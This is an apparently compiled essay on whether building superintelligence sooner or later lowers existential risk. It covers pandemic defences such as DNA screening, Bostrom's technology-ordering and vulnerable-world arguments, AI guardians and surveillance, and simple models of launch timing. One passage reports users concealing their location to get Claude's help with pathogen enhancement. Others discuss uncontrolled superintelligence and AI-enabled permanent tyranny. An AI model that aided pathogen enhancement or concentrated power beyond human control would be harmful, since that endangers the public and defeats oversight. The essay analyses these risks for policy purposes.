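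In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that it cannot invent entirely new ones or make up for a lack of specialised supplies. The researcher concludes that the most important defence is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. If so, preparing for natural pandemics would also reduce much of the near-term danger from engineered ones.

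### What decides between attack and defence

An attacker has to succeed only once, because a contagious disease then spreads on its own. Defenders have to reach most of the population before the disease does. If infections double every four days, an outbreak is about 180 times smaller when the response begins if it begins thirty days sooner.

Design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna, an American company, had designed its vaccine by 13 January. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two of those days.

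Testing the vaccine and building up production took the rest of the year. Distribution took longer still, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An AI could plan trials and factories better, and might predict side effects well enough to shorten some tests. But regulators would want evidence that its predictions were reliable, and the most convincing evidence would come from earlier trials. Scientists designed the vaccine quickly only because they had studied related viruses for years. A superintelligence could save far more time if an outbreak came from a less familiar virus.

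These stages can be sped up without superintelligence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine to be ready within 100 days of a new threat's discovery. Gregory Barnsley and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting this target for Covid-19 would have prevented about 8 million deaths. Reaching it depends largely on money and preparation, such as early research on likely virus families and factories that stay ready between pandemics.

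The number of people able to carry out an attack matters as much as the speed of the response. Suppose that 10,000 people could cause a pandemic and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying and succeeding in a given year. The yearly risk would be 0.1 percent. If AI raised the number of people to a million and nothing else changed, the risk would be almost 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that if many malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it", as quoted in Transformer.

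Developers are likely to release many weaker systems before they build a superintelligence, and some of these will be open models that anyone can run privately. A superintelligence that only responsible people could use might strengthen the defence without adding attackers, but these earlier systems could add them. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can at least watch for misuse. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Nobody could have monitored the same requests to an open model on a private computer. Speeding up all AI development to reach a protective superintelligence would also bring these weaker systems forward, possibly before factories, clinics and stockpiles were ready for the consequences.

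### Defences that need no superintelligence

**Sequencing wastewater.** Infected people shed a pathogen's genetic material into sewers, often before they see a doctor. Smruthi Karthikeyan and her colleagues (2022) found new coronavirus variants in San Diego's wastewater up to 14 days before tests on patients did. In 2022, British scientists also found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the authorities offered extra vaccinations to children there before anyone had become paralysed. Since 2020, the United States has run a national wastewater monitoring system that covers more than a third of its population. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the system's budget by about four fifths.

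Most wastewater programmes test only for particular known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could also reveal an unfamiliar or engineered virus. SecureBio and its partners do this in several American cities, but few other places do. The method is expensive, and it cannot detect an outbreak until many people have been infected.

**Clean indoor air.** Many dangerous diseases spread through shared indoor air. Filters and ventilation remove germs from the air, and ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling kill them. In a 2009 study, Rod Escombe and his colleagues piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients at a hospital in Lima to guinea pigs. About 35 percent of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with under 10 percent of those that breathed the air when the ward's ultraviolet lamps were on.

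Results in everyday settings are less consistent. In one Italian region, schools with mechanical ventilation had at least 74 percent fewer coronavirus infections than schools without it, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found only a small reduction in respiratory infections, perhaps because residents were also infected in untreated rooms. In 2023, ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a voluntary standard for controlling airborne infection, but few governments require anything similar.

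**Protective equipment.** A good respirator filters out germs whether or not anyone has identified them. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and his colleagues (2022) found that promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic coronavirus infections by about 11 percent, even though fewer than half of the villagers wore masks properly. Rubber respirators with replaceable filters seal much better than surgical masks and can last for years. At about $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion.

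Governments have rarely bought enough respirators. In early 2020 the United States had about 1 percent of the disposable respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Stockpiles also have to be near the people who need them, since workers who supply food, water or electricity may need respirators within days.

Masks and cleaner air reduce transmission more together than either does alone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and each measure halves transmission, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure has to work perfectly or be tailored to a known disease. A more contagious disease would require stronger measures, and people would have to keep them up until a vaccine arrived.

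**Screening DNA orders.** Researchers often buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this practice to voluntary efforts in the 2000s. Members of the main voluntary screening consortium held about 80 percent of the market, according to an older Science|Business article, *US launches new controls to guard against AI*.

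On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and institutions that break the rules could lose federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could revoke it.

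*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes experts who called the new US rules on synthetic DNA real progress but saw several weaknesses. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would receive enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to newly sold machines. She considers screening one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

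Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all American suppliers, and The Scientist reports that California is considering its own law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies might adopt American rules to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these goals would take laws, money and better software, but nothing close to superintelligence.

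Screening would not stop a government that makes its own DNA. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that bans such weapons, and the treaty still has no system of inspections. Better AI might help inspectors tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, but a government would still have to let them in. Respirators and clean air would protect people from a state's weapon as well as from a terrorist's, so a country that fears its neighbours has a reason to pay for them without waiting for other countries to agree.

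## Dangerous technologies that do not yet exist

Governments can buy respirators and screen DNA orders because they know roughly how an engineered disease would spread, but they cannot prepare as directly for weapons that nobody has invented. The oldest careful argument for using superintelligence as protection is about such weapons, and it depends on which inventions come first.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

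Around 2000, many people who thought about humanity's long-term future worried about advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects by putting individual molecules in place. Living cells assemble proteins in a similar way, so some forms of it are clearly possible. A mature version could produce medicines and computer chips, but also weapons, perhaps including tiny self-copying machines with no natural predators.

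In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote on a mailing list that he could see no way for nanotechnology to develop without ending in a short war. He calculated humanity's chance of survival by multiplying three probabilities: that AI comes first, that a friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build an AI makes it friendly. If these were 60, 90 and 50 percent, for example, the chance of survival would be 27 percent. He believed at the time that he knew how to build a friendly AI. He has since become one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence and co-wrote the book behind the If Anyone Builds It website.

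Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, while allowing that humanity might survive nanotechnology without it. If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could then reduce or eliminate the danger from nanotechnology. But if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then survive superintelligence too. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

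Suppose that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance if people face it without superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology harmless, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28 percent. In general, if superintelligence has risk s and nanotechnology has risk n, putting superintelligence first lowers the total by n(1 − s). This is positive unless nanotechnology is perfectly safe or superintelligence is certain to be fatal, so superintelligence should come first even if it is far more dangerous than nanotechnology.

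That conclusion holds only if each risk is the same size whichever technology comes first and superintelligence removes the nanotechnology risk completely. The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28% |
| Haste raises the risk from superintelligence to 30% | 30% | 28% |
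| Extra time halves the risk from a later superintelligence | 20% | 19% |
| Superintelligence only halves the nanotechnology risk | 24% | 28% |
| Superintelligence doubles the nanotechnology risk | 36% | 28% |

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought that a friendly AI would help people cope with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not help them make AI friendly. It might make that harder, because extremely powerful molecular computers would let people build an AI with less understanding of how it worked. He also pointed out that one well-funded group can speed up a helpful technology by itself, whereas slowing a dangerous one requires broad agreement, and abandoning it requires nearly everyone to agree.

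In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claimed that superintelligence would also virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes (quoted in a blog's 2020 summary of the book, also titled *Superintelligence*). But he added that a later superintelligence might be safer, because people would have had more time to learn how to control it.

An earlier technology could also make the arrival of superintelligence less abrupt. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, discusses software copies of human brains, which some people hope to create before AI. A transition to AI might still follow, but it should be less explosive because the copies would already be numerous and fast. If this halved the risk from superintelligence, the other order would become the better one in the example.

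The argument also assumes that nanotechnology is coming fairly soon whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. More than twenty years after Bostrom's paper, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, while AI has advanced enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect nanotechnology to come late even if AI greatly speeds up research. Superintelligence therefore looks likely to arrive before nanotechnology, as Bostrom wanted, without any special effort to speed it up. Anyone using his argument for acceleration today needs a different example of a technology, one that could plausibly arrive before superintelligence.

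### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom extended the worry to inventions that nobody has thought of. He compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that discovered it. He noted that people are good at inventing technologies but have no way to uninvent them.

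Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets out the exact claim. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
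- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The United States spent more than $20 billion in today's money to develop the first ones, but nobody could have known beforehand that they would be so difficult to make. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only roughly $50,000. People are protected because nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and which governments guard. If people could make nuclear weapons from common materials, they would probably have destroyed many cities by now.

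A civilisation might not notice it lived in such a world. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to pull the oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once a chemist learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, a single fire could spread across the planet.

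The fact that nature has not already caused such a disaster is reasonable evidence that chance events won't easily cause one, but it is much weaker evidence about inventions. The argument from humanity's long survival has the same limit. Molecules can combine in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing have tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations, but someone who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones directly.

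None of this shows that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom called it an open question and thought only that we can't reasonably be confident there is none. Nielsen suggests comparing Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which even a semi-anarchic civilisation is extremely unlikely to find a technology that would almost certainly end it. Nielsen used to assume the friendly view and now doubts it. Engineered pathogens are the closest thing to a black ball anyone has identified.

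People have sometimes stopped before developing a technology they suspected was dangerous. Until recently, some biologists were working towards mirror bacteria, in which every molecule would be a mirror image of its normal form. As Nielsen recounts, some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through the biosphere and cause mass extinctions. Many of the researchers involved published a warning in the journal *Science* and gave up the work. They foresaw the danger and acted on it without help from a superintelligence. However, a small group was able to stop the project because very few laboratories could have attempted it. This kind of restraint would fail for a technology that a million people could make.

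### A superintelligent guardian

If the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, it needs far better policing, global government, or both. A superintelligence could in principle provide them. In 2003, Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could probably develop weapons capable of safely disarming a nuclear power. A friendly system with that much power could detect and stop anyone building a doomsday weapon.

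In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited guardian, which he called an "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would watch the world through a powerful surveillance network. It would prevent people from developing dangerous technologies, including an uncontrolled superintelligence, until they understood superintelligence well enough to build it safely. Its designers would give it a strong inhibition against increasing its own intelligence, and it would eventually have to hand over its power.

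Yudkowsky had already described a problem with such plans in his 2008 chapter. An AI with a limit on its intelligence makes a lasting difference only if it can defeat AIs without such a limit or prevent anyone from building them. Otherwise people will keep building AIs until one has no limit. The Nanny would therefore have to be limited enough for people to trust it but strong enough to control every government and laboratory on Earth. Such a system may be possible, particularly if it starts before anyone else is close to superintelligence, but aligning it would be nearly as important as aligning a superintelligence.

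**Surveillance.** Bostrom's 2019 paper describes an extreme version of the policing that a vulnerable world might need. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for signs of forbidden activity, and human officers would examine suspicious cases. AI makes this far cheaper than it would have been for twentieth-century secret police, who needed people to listen. Mistakes would still be common because so many people would be monitored. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,000 new innocent people to investigate daily. Raising the threshold for flagging someone would reduce that number but let more real attackers through.

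How much surveillance people would need depends on the technology. Inspectors can reduce the danger from nuclear weapons by tracking uranium and plutonium, without listening to private conversations. Only a weapon made from ordinary materials with ordinary equipment would require them to watch everybody. There may also be less intrusive methods. Nielsen sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" in his notes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for technologies that can verify an agreement while protecting people's privacy. Neither idea requires a superintelligence in principle, though advanced AI might make both much easier to put into practice.

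**Concentrated power.** A guardian able to stop every dangerous project could also stop every rebellion. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that check, and they expect such a regime to last much longer than past ones. Some institutions have lasted for centuries because people can copy their religious texts or constitutions exactly, and an AI could in effect preserve a whole government in the same way. A global government with these tools and no foreign competitors might never fall.

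A permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so any comparison of the risks with and without a guardian has to include it. Suppose that dangerous inventions carry a total risk of 10 percent, and that a guardian would reduce this to 1 percent but would have a 12 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk with the guardian would be about 13 percent, which is higher than the risk without it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but anyone who proposes a guardian has to show both that it would work and that it would be unlikely to become a permanent tyranny.

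### If the dangers arrive together

Bostrom's paper gives a reason to doubt that superintelligence and nanotechnology are separate inventions, although he treats them that way when he compares the two orders in which they could arrive. He predicts that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing and advanced weapons. If so, building superintelligence first would bring nanotechnology forward by decades or centuries.

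Nielsen bases his objection in a 2025 essay on what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Superintelligence might rapidly find recipes that humans would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have discovered. Nielsen doubts that alignment would be enough, because he thinks the fundamental danger is the power this knowledge gives people, which exists whether or not the AI escapes human control.

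Nielsen thinks that even work on alignment may speed up the process. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very popular product. That success helped start a race between companies. Nielsen says that people often mistake control of a superintelligence for safety from its effects, but he does not say that alignment is useless.

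Bostrom and Nielsen disagree here largely because they imagine different numbers of superintelligences. A single friendly superintelligence can invent nanotechnology and withhold the dangerous parts. If rival governments and companies control many superintelligences, they all get nanotechnology at about the same time. Nielsen expects other groups to build their own superintelligence unless a single organisation gains totalitarian dominance. So the order-of-inventions argument works best in a world with one dominant superintelligence, where the risk of permanent tyranny is also greatest.

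MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how quickly the other technologies might arrive. In early 2025, they estimated that each year AI companies could run ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same hardware than the year before, and that the amount of hardware for running models was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these trends multiply the amount of research AI can do by about 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

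MacAskill and Moorhouse then use an economic model to estimate how much progress research will produce. It accounts for discoveries becoming harder as people use up the easy ones, and for the fact that doubling the number of researchers does not double their output. In this model, getting a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, which starts when AI matches human researchers, effort grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold over ten years.

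Faster thinking does not make experiments run faster, just as it does not speed up vaccine trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold, still far below their forecast. They add that average progress could be very fast even if a few fields hardly moved. That is reasonable as a claim about the average, but safety depends heavily on which fields move. Software for guiding drones could improve quickly through simulation, while protecting people from drones might have to wait for factories.

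A thought experiment compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such a decade would be like. In it, physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum.

Several of the dangers they expect need no exotic discoveries:

- An explosive or poisonous drone could be the size of a large beetle. One for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.
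- Robots that build factories and more robots could expand industry so much that countries could afford vastly larger nuclear arsenals.
- Even peaceful technology could cause great harm on this scale. If fusion reactors produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the change would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. They also expect some dangers to appear before there is an aligned superintelligence to deal with them. In 2003 Bostrom thought that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days, which would leave little time for anything else to happen. If it takes years, AGI could help people invent new weapons in the meantime. Humanity would then face the dangerous technologies before superintelligence, the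 order Bostrom wanted to avoid.

### Would defence keep up?

Optimists reply that AI would speed up defence and cooperation as well as weapons. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* for accelerating defensive technologies, an approach he calls "d/acc". It resembles Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. People can influence which technologies come first even if they will eventually invent them all.

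In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces the idea of making attack impractical to the Mohists, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi during the Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves. They ultimately failed, since the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

Yudkowsky argues that defence usually arrives late because it takes more sophistication than attack. People had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and they used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. There is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that building and operating a drone swarm now costs much less than protecting against one. These examples may be somewhat selective, since vaccines eventually eradicated smallpox and good encryption is very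 hard to break. But the smallpox vaccine took centuries to arrive, and eradicating the disease took nearly two more. A civilisation might not survive a similar delay in defending against a worse weapon.

A simple calculation shows when speeding everything up would help. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to design and one year to build. The defence also takes five years to design, but ten to install because it has to protect everybody. If work on both starts at the same time, the weapon is ready after six years and the defence after fifteen, so people are exposed for nine years.

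If AI made design ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the weapon would be ready after a year and a half and the defence after ten and a half years, so people would still be exposed for nine years. If AI also halved the time for building and installation, the gap would shrink to four and a half years. In this example, only faster construction shortens the exposure, and it depends on robots, factories and permits as much as on intelligence.

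The same example can test the claim that compression is dangerous. Suppose humanity invents ten such weapons, and each carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe per year until its defence is ready. If they arrive one after another over a century, the total risk is about 36 percent. If all ten arrive at the start of a single decade, the yearly risk is about ten times as high, but the total is still 36 percent, because each weapon threatens people for nine years in either case. If AI halved the time between each weapon and its defence, the total would fall to about 20 percent. The yearly risk can therefore be high during the transition even if the total risk is lower.

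On the person-affecting view, however, the timing matters by itself. A person with forty years left would face only about four of the weapons if they came slowly, for a total risk of about 17 percent, but all ten if they came at once. A superintelligence might also lengthen that person's life or cure their diseases, and these benefits would have to be weighed against the added risk.

The calculation also leaves out the main reason to expect compression to make things worse, which is that governments would have to deal with ten emergencies at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped make the decisions during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. If haste doubled the yearly risk from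 each weapon, the total risk in the compressed decade would rise from 36 to about 60 percent. Halving the gaps would then only bring it back to 36 percent.

AI could help governments decide and cooperate faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rival countries could send AI delegates to negotiate with access to each other's secrets. The delegates would report only the agreement and delete everything else, so neither country would have to reveal its weaknesses to the other. They could help prevent new arms races, but countries would have to trust them first, as with using AI to prevent nuclear war. Legislatures and diplomats would also need time to approve any agreement.

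The reply about defence is therefore plausible for dangers that people can prepare for early. In the example, the gap would disappear if the defenders started nine years before the attackers. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* argues that the United States should use AI to prepare defences early, because AI will not automatically solve the most important problems first or neutralise the risks it creates. As with pandemics, much of this work needs only narrow AI and money.

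Nobody can start early on a defence against a weapon they have not imagined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most coming technological developments may be ones nobody has yet imagined. Against unimagined weapons, a general problem-solver would be more useful than any collection of specialised tools. This is the best remaining reason to want a superintelligence to protect against future technologies. But if Nielsen is right, many of those weapons would exist only because somebody had built a superintelligence that could invent them.

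## Whether building superintelligence sooner or later lowers total risk

A superintelligence might protect people against weapons that nobody has imagined, but only if people survive its arrival. Each year of delay exposes humanity to another year of the risks that exist without superintelligence, but also gives researchers another year to make its arrival safer. Even if humanity will eventually need superintelligence, whether building it sooner or later lowers total risk depends on which of these effects is larger.

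### A simple model

In 2021 Binder published a minimal model of this choice, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as trading accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of the transition. Suppose that humanity faces a baseline risk of h a year, and that building superintelligence at time T carries a one-off risk of p(T). If a successful launch ends the baseline risk, the chance of surviving both is

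e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

The first part is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. Suppose also that alignment research makes p fall at a rate of g a year, so that p(T) = p₀e^(−gT), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. Waiting another year then lowers the launch risk by about gp. It costs about h(1 − p), because a catastrophe during that year makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The gain and the cost are equal when

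p = h / (g + h)

People should therefore wait until p falls to this level, which takes (1/g) × ln(p₀(g + h)/h) years. If p is already lower, they should launch immediately.

The table assumes a launch risk of 20 percent today that falls at 5 percent a year. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The first baseline comes roughly from the superforecasters' medians for the listed dangers other than AI, and the second comes from Ord's estimates without AI. The last two baselines are also illustrative.

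| Baseline risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 138 years | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| 0.08% | 51 years | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| 0.2% | 33 years | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |

Launching today would give an 80 percent chance of survival in every row. With a baseline risk of 0.2 percent, waiting would raise that chance by ten percentage points. With a baseline risk of 1 percent, waiting would add almost nothing, because the risk from waiting grows nearly as fast as the risk from launching falls.

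In this example, an immediate launch is best only if the baseline risk is above 1.25 percent a year, or about 71 percent a century. Ord's figures imply about a tenth of that. Even at Ord's baseline, an immediate launch is best if waiting lowers the launch risk by less than about a third of a percent a year. People who disagree about timing may therefore agree about the risk of nuclear war and pandemics but disagree about how quickly alignment research is progressing.

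The model also implies that some governments would launch earlier than is good for everyone else. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction would launch once the risk fell to 17 percent, while on Ord's baseline, humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is below 2 percent. A new safety technique that cut the launch risk from 25 to 15 percent could therefore do harm, because the government would stop waiting and launch.

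### If the baseline risk changes

If the baseline risk is constant, the model always favors building superintelligence eventually, however dangerous it is. Without superintelligence, extinction is certain in the long run, so even a small chance of escape is better than none. The assumption of constant risk therefore already implies that humanity needs superintelligence, and the model only helps decide when to build it.

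The answer changes if people can lower the baseline risk themselves. Suppose it starts at 0.2 percent a year and halves every fifty years. The total over the whole future is then about 13 percent, so never building superintelligence is safer than launching it today at a risk of 20 percent. Launching it after about 45 years is safer still, with a 92 percent chance of survival compared with 87 percent if nobody ever builds it. In this example superintelligence is useful, but humanity would probably survive without it.

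Superintelligence may also remove only some of the baseline risk, as the earlier discussion of treaties and power lines suggests. In that case, waiting adds only the risk that superintelligence would have removed. If it could remove half of a 0.08 percent baseline, the best wait in the first example would rise from 51 to about 65 years.

### Which dangers favour haste

McAleese compared the same two effects using Ord's estimates. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He went above Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI because that estimate assumes people will put serious effort into safety first, and he stayed below 90 percent because researchers had already done some alignment work. He also guessed that each further year of work would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take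 about fifty years. He assumed steady progress because he expected opposing effects to roughly cancel out. Progress slows because the easiest problems get solved first, but it speeds up as the field grows and researchers can study systems more like the final one.

The table gives the risks he set against this, with each century's total spread evenly over its years.

| Danger | Per century | Per year |
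|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics and other future technologies | 8% | 0.08% |

The first five are state risks. Together they add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, some 300 times less than the one percentage point by which McAleese expects a year of alignment research to reduce risk. He concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much added risk. On his figures, the delay would add about 3 percentage points.

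Future technologies are the exception. McAleese treats them as step risks, and their total of 8 percent is close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. He therefore sees them as the strongest reason to hurry, as Bostrom does in his argument about nanotechnology. He thinks acceleration might lower total risk if these risks turned out to be larger than the risk from AI, or were growing.

Comparing total risks over the century does not settle when to launch, however. If the 8 percent is spread evenly, a year's delay adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk, while McAleese expects it to remove about twelve times as much. A fifty-year delay would add about 4 points and remove up to 50. McAleese says one more year of delay might still help, though he would not extend this to centuries.

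Timing matters more if a dangerous technology is due on a particular date. In the earlier example, with a launch risk of 20 percent and a baseline of 0.08 percent, suppose that a new weapon will also arrive in 20 years and carry a one-off risk of 5 percent. Launching superintelligence just before the weapon arrives gives a 91 percent chance of survival, compared with 90 percent for waiting the full 51 years and 80 percent for launching today. The weapon is therefore a reason to launch about 30 years earlier, but not to launch immediately.

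McAleese argues that his rough guesses are good enough because the risks he compares differ by orders of magnitude. This is convincing for the state risks, where he could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still reach the same conclusion, but much less so for future technologies, where the ratio is about twelve. If alignment research reduced the risk from superintelligence by 0.05 percentage points a year instead of 1, his figures would support building it sooner.

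McAleese also considers how waiting might make superintelligence more dangerous. If developers held back while computers kept getting cheaper, unused computing power would build up, which is called a hardware overhang. More and more groups could then afford to build a superintelligence, including groups too small to have a safety team. In the worst case, anybody could build one on a personal computer. A war between great powers during the delay could also end the cooperation that made the delay possible. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress as well, which would give researchers more time without creating the overhang.

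### Growth, wealth and a safe era

Economists have studied the related question of whether faster growth makes humanity safer. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who went on to argue for an American race to superintelligence, built a model of this, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. In Bostrom's summary of the original version, humanity is going through a "time of perils", when people can already make technologies that could destroy them but are still too poor to pay for much protection. As people grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them, while staying alive matters as much as ever, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve long-run survival, even if it made the near future riskier.

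Suppose the dangerous period would last a hundred years, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year. The total risk would be about 9.5 percent. If growth were twice as fast, the period might last fifty years, and the total would fall as long as the yearly risk less than doubled. At 0.15 percent a year, for instance, the total would be about 7 percent.

This is a good argument against deliberate economic stagnation, but it only weakly supports accelerating superintelligence. The benefit comes from wealth that people choose to spend on protection. Building solar panels or vaccine factories faster adds to that wealth at little risk, whereas superintelligence would be one of the technologies that make the period dangerous. A sudden boom would also leave governments little time to spend their new wealth on inspectors, shelters and safety research.

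Stanford economist Charles Jones models the choice more directly in a 2024 paper, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best length depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Suppose a year of ordinary life is worth 6 units to somebody and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. That person should accept at most a one in seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited riches. Without that limit, they might accept a much higher risk.

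Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it also lowers mortality, because they would be risking their lives for longer lives, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra possessions, such as a tenth car.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the higher the baseline risk of extinction, the less it is worth to prevent any one catastrophe, unless a safe era follows. This is a difficulty for anyone who claims both a high baseline risk and enormous stakes. If humanity faced a constant risk of 1 percent a year, it could expect to last about another hundred years. Preventing a single danger that had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity would then gain about one year on average. At a constant risk of 0.01 percent a year, humanity could expect to last 10,000 years, and preventing the same danger would gain about a hundred.

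Advocates of superintelligence can answer that it would create the safe era. This makes their case consistent, but it also means that a failed launch would lose much more. If success meant a billion years of safety, each percentage point of launch risk would take away ten million expected years. The time lost to a thirty-year delay would be trivial in comparison, and only the baseline risk during the delay would matter. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* similarly showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be justified if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

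### Bostrom's argument from ageing

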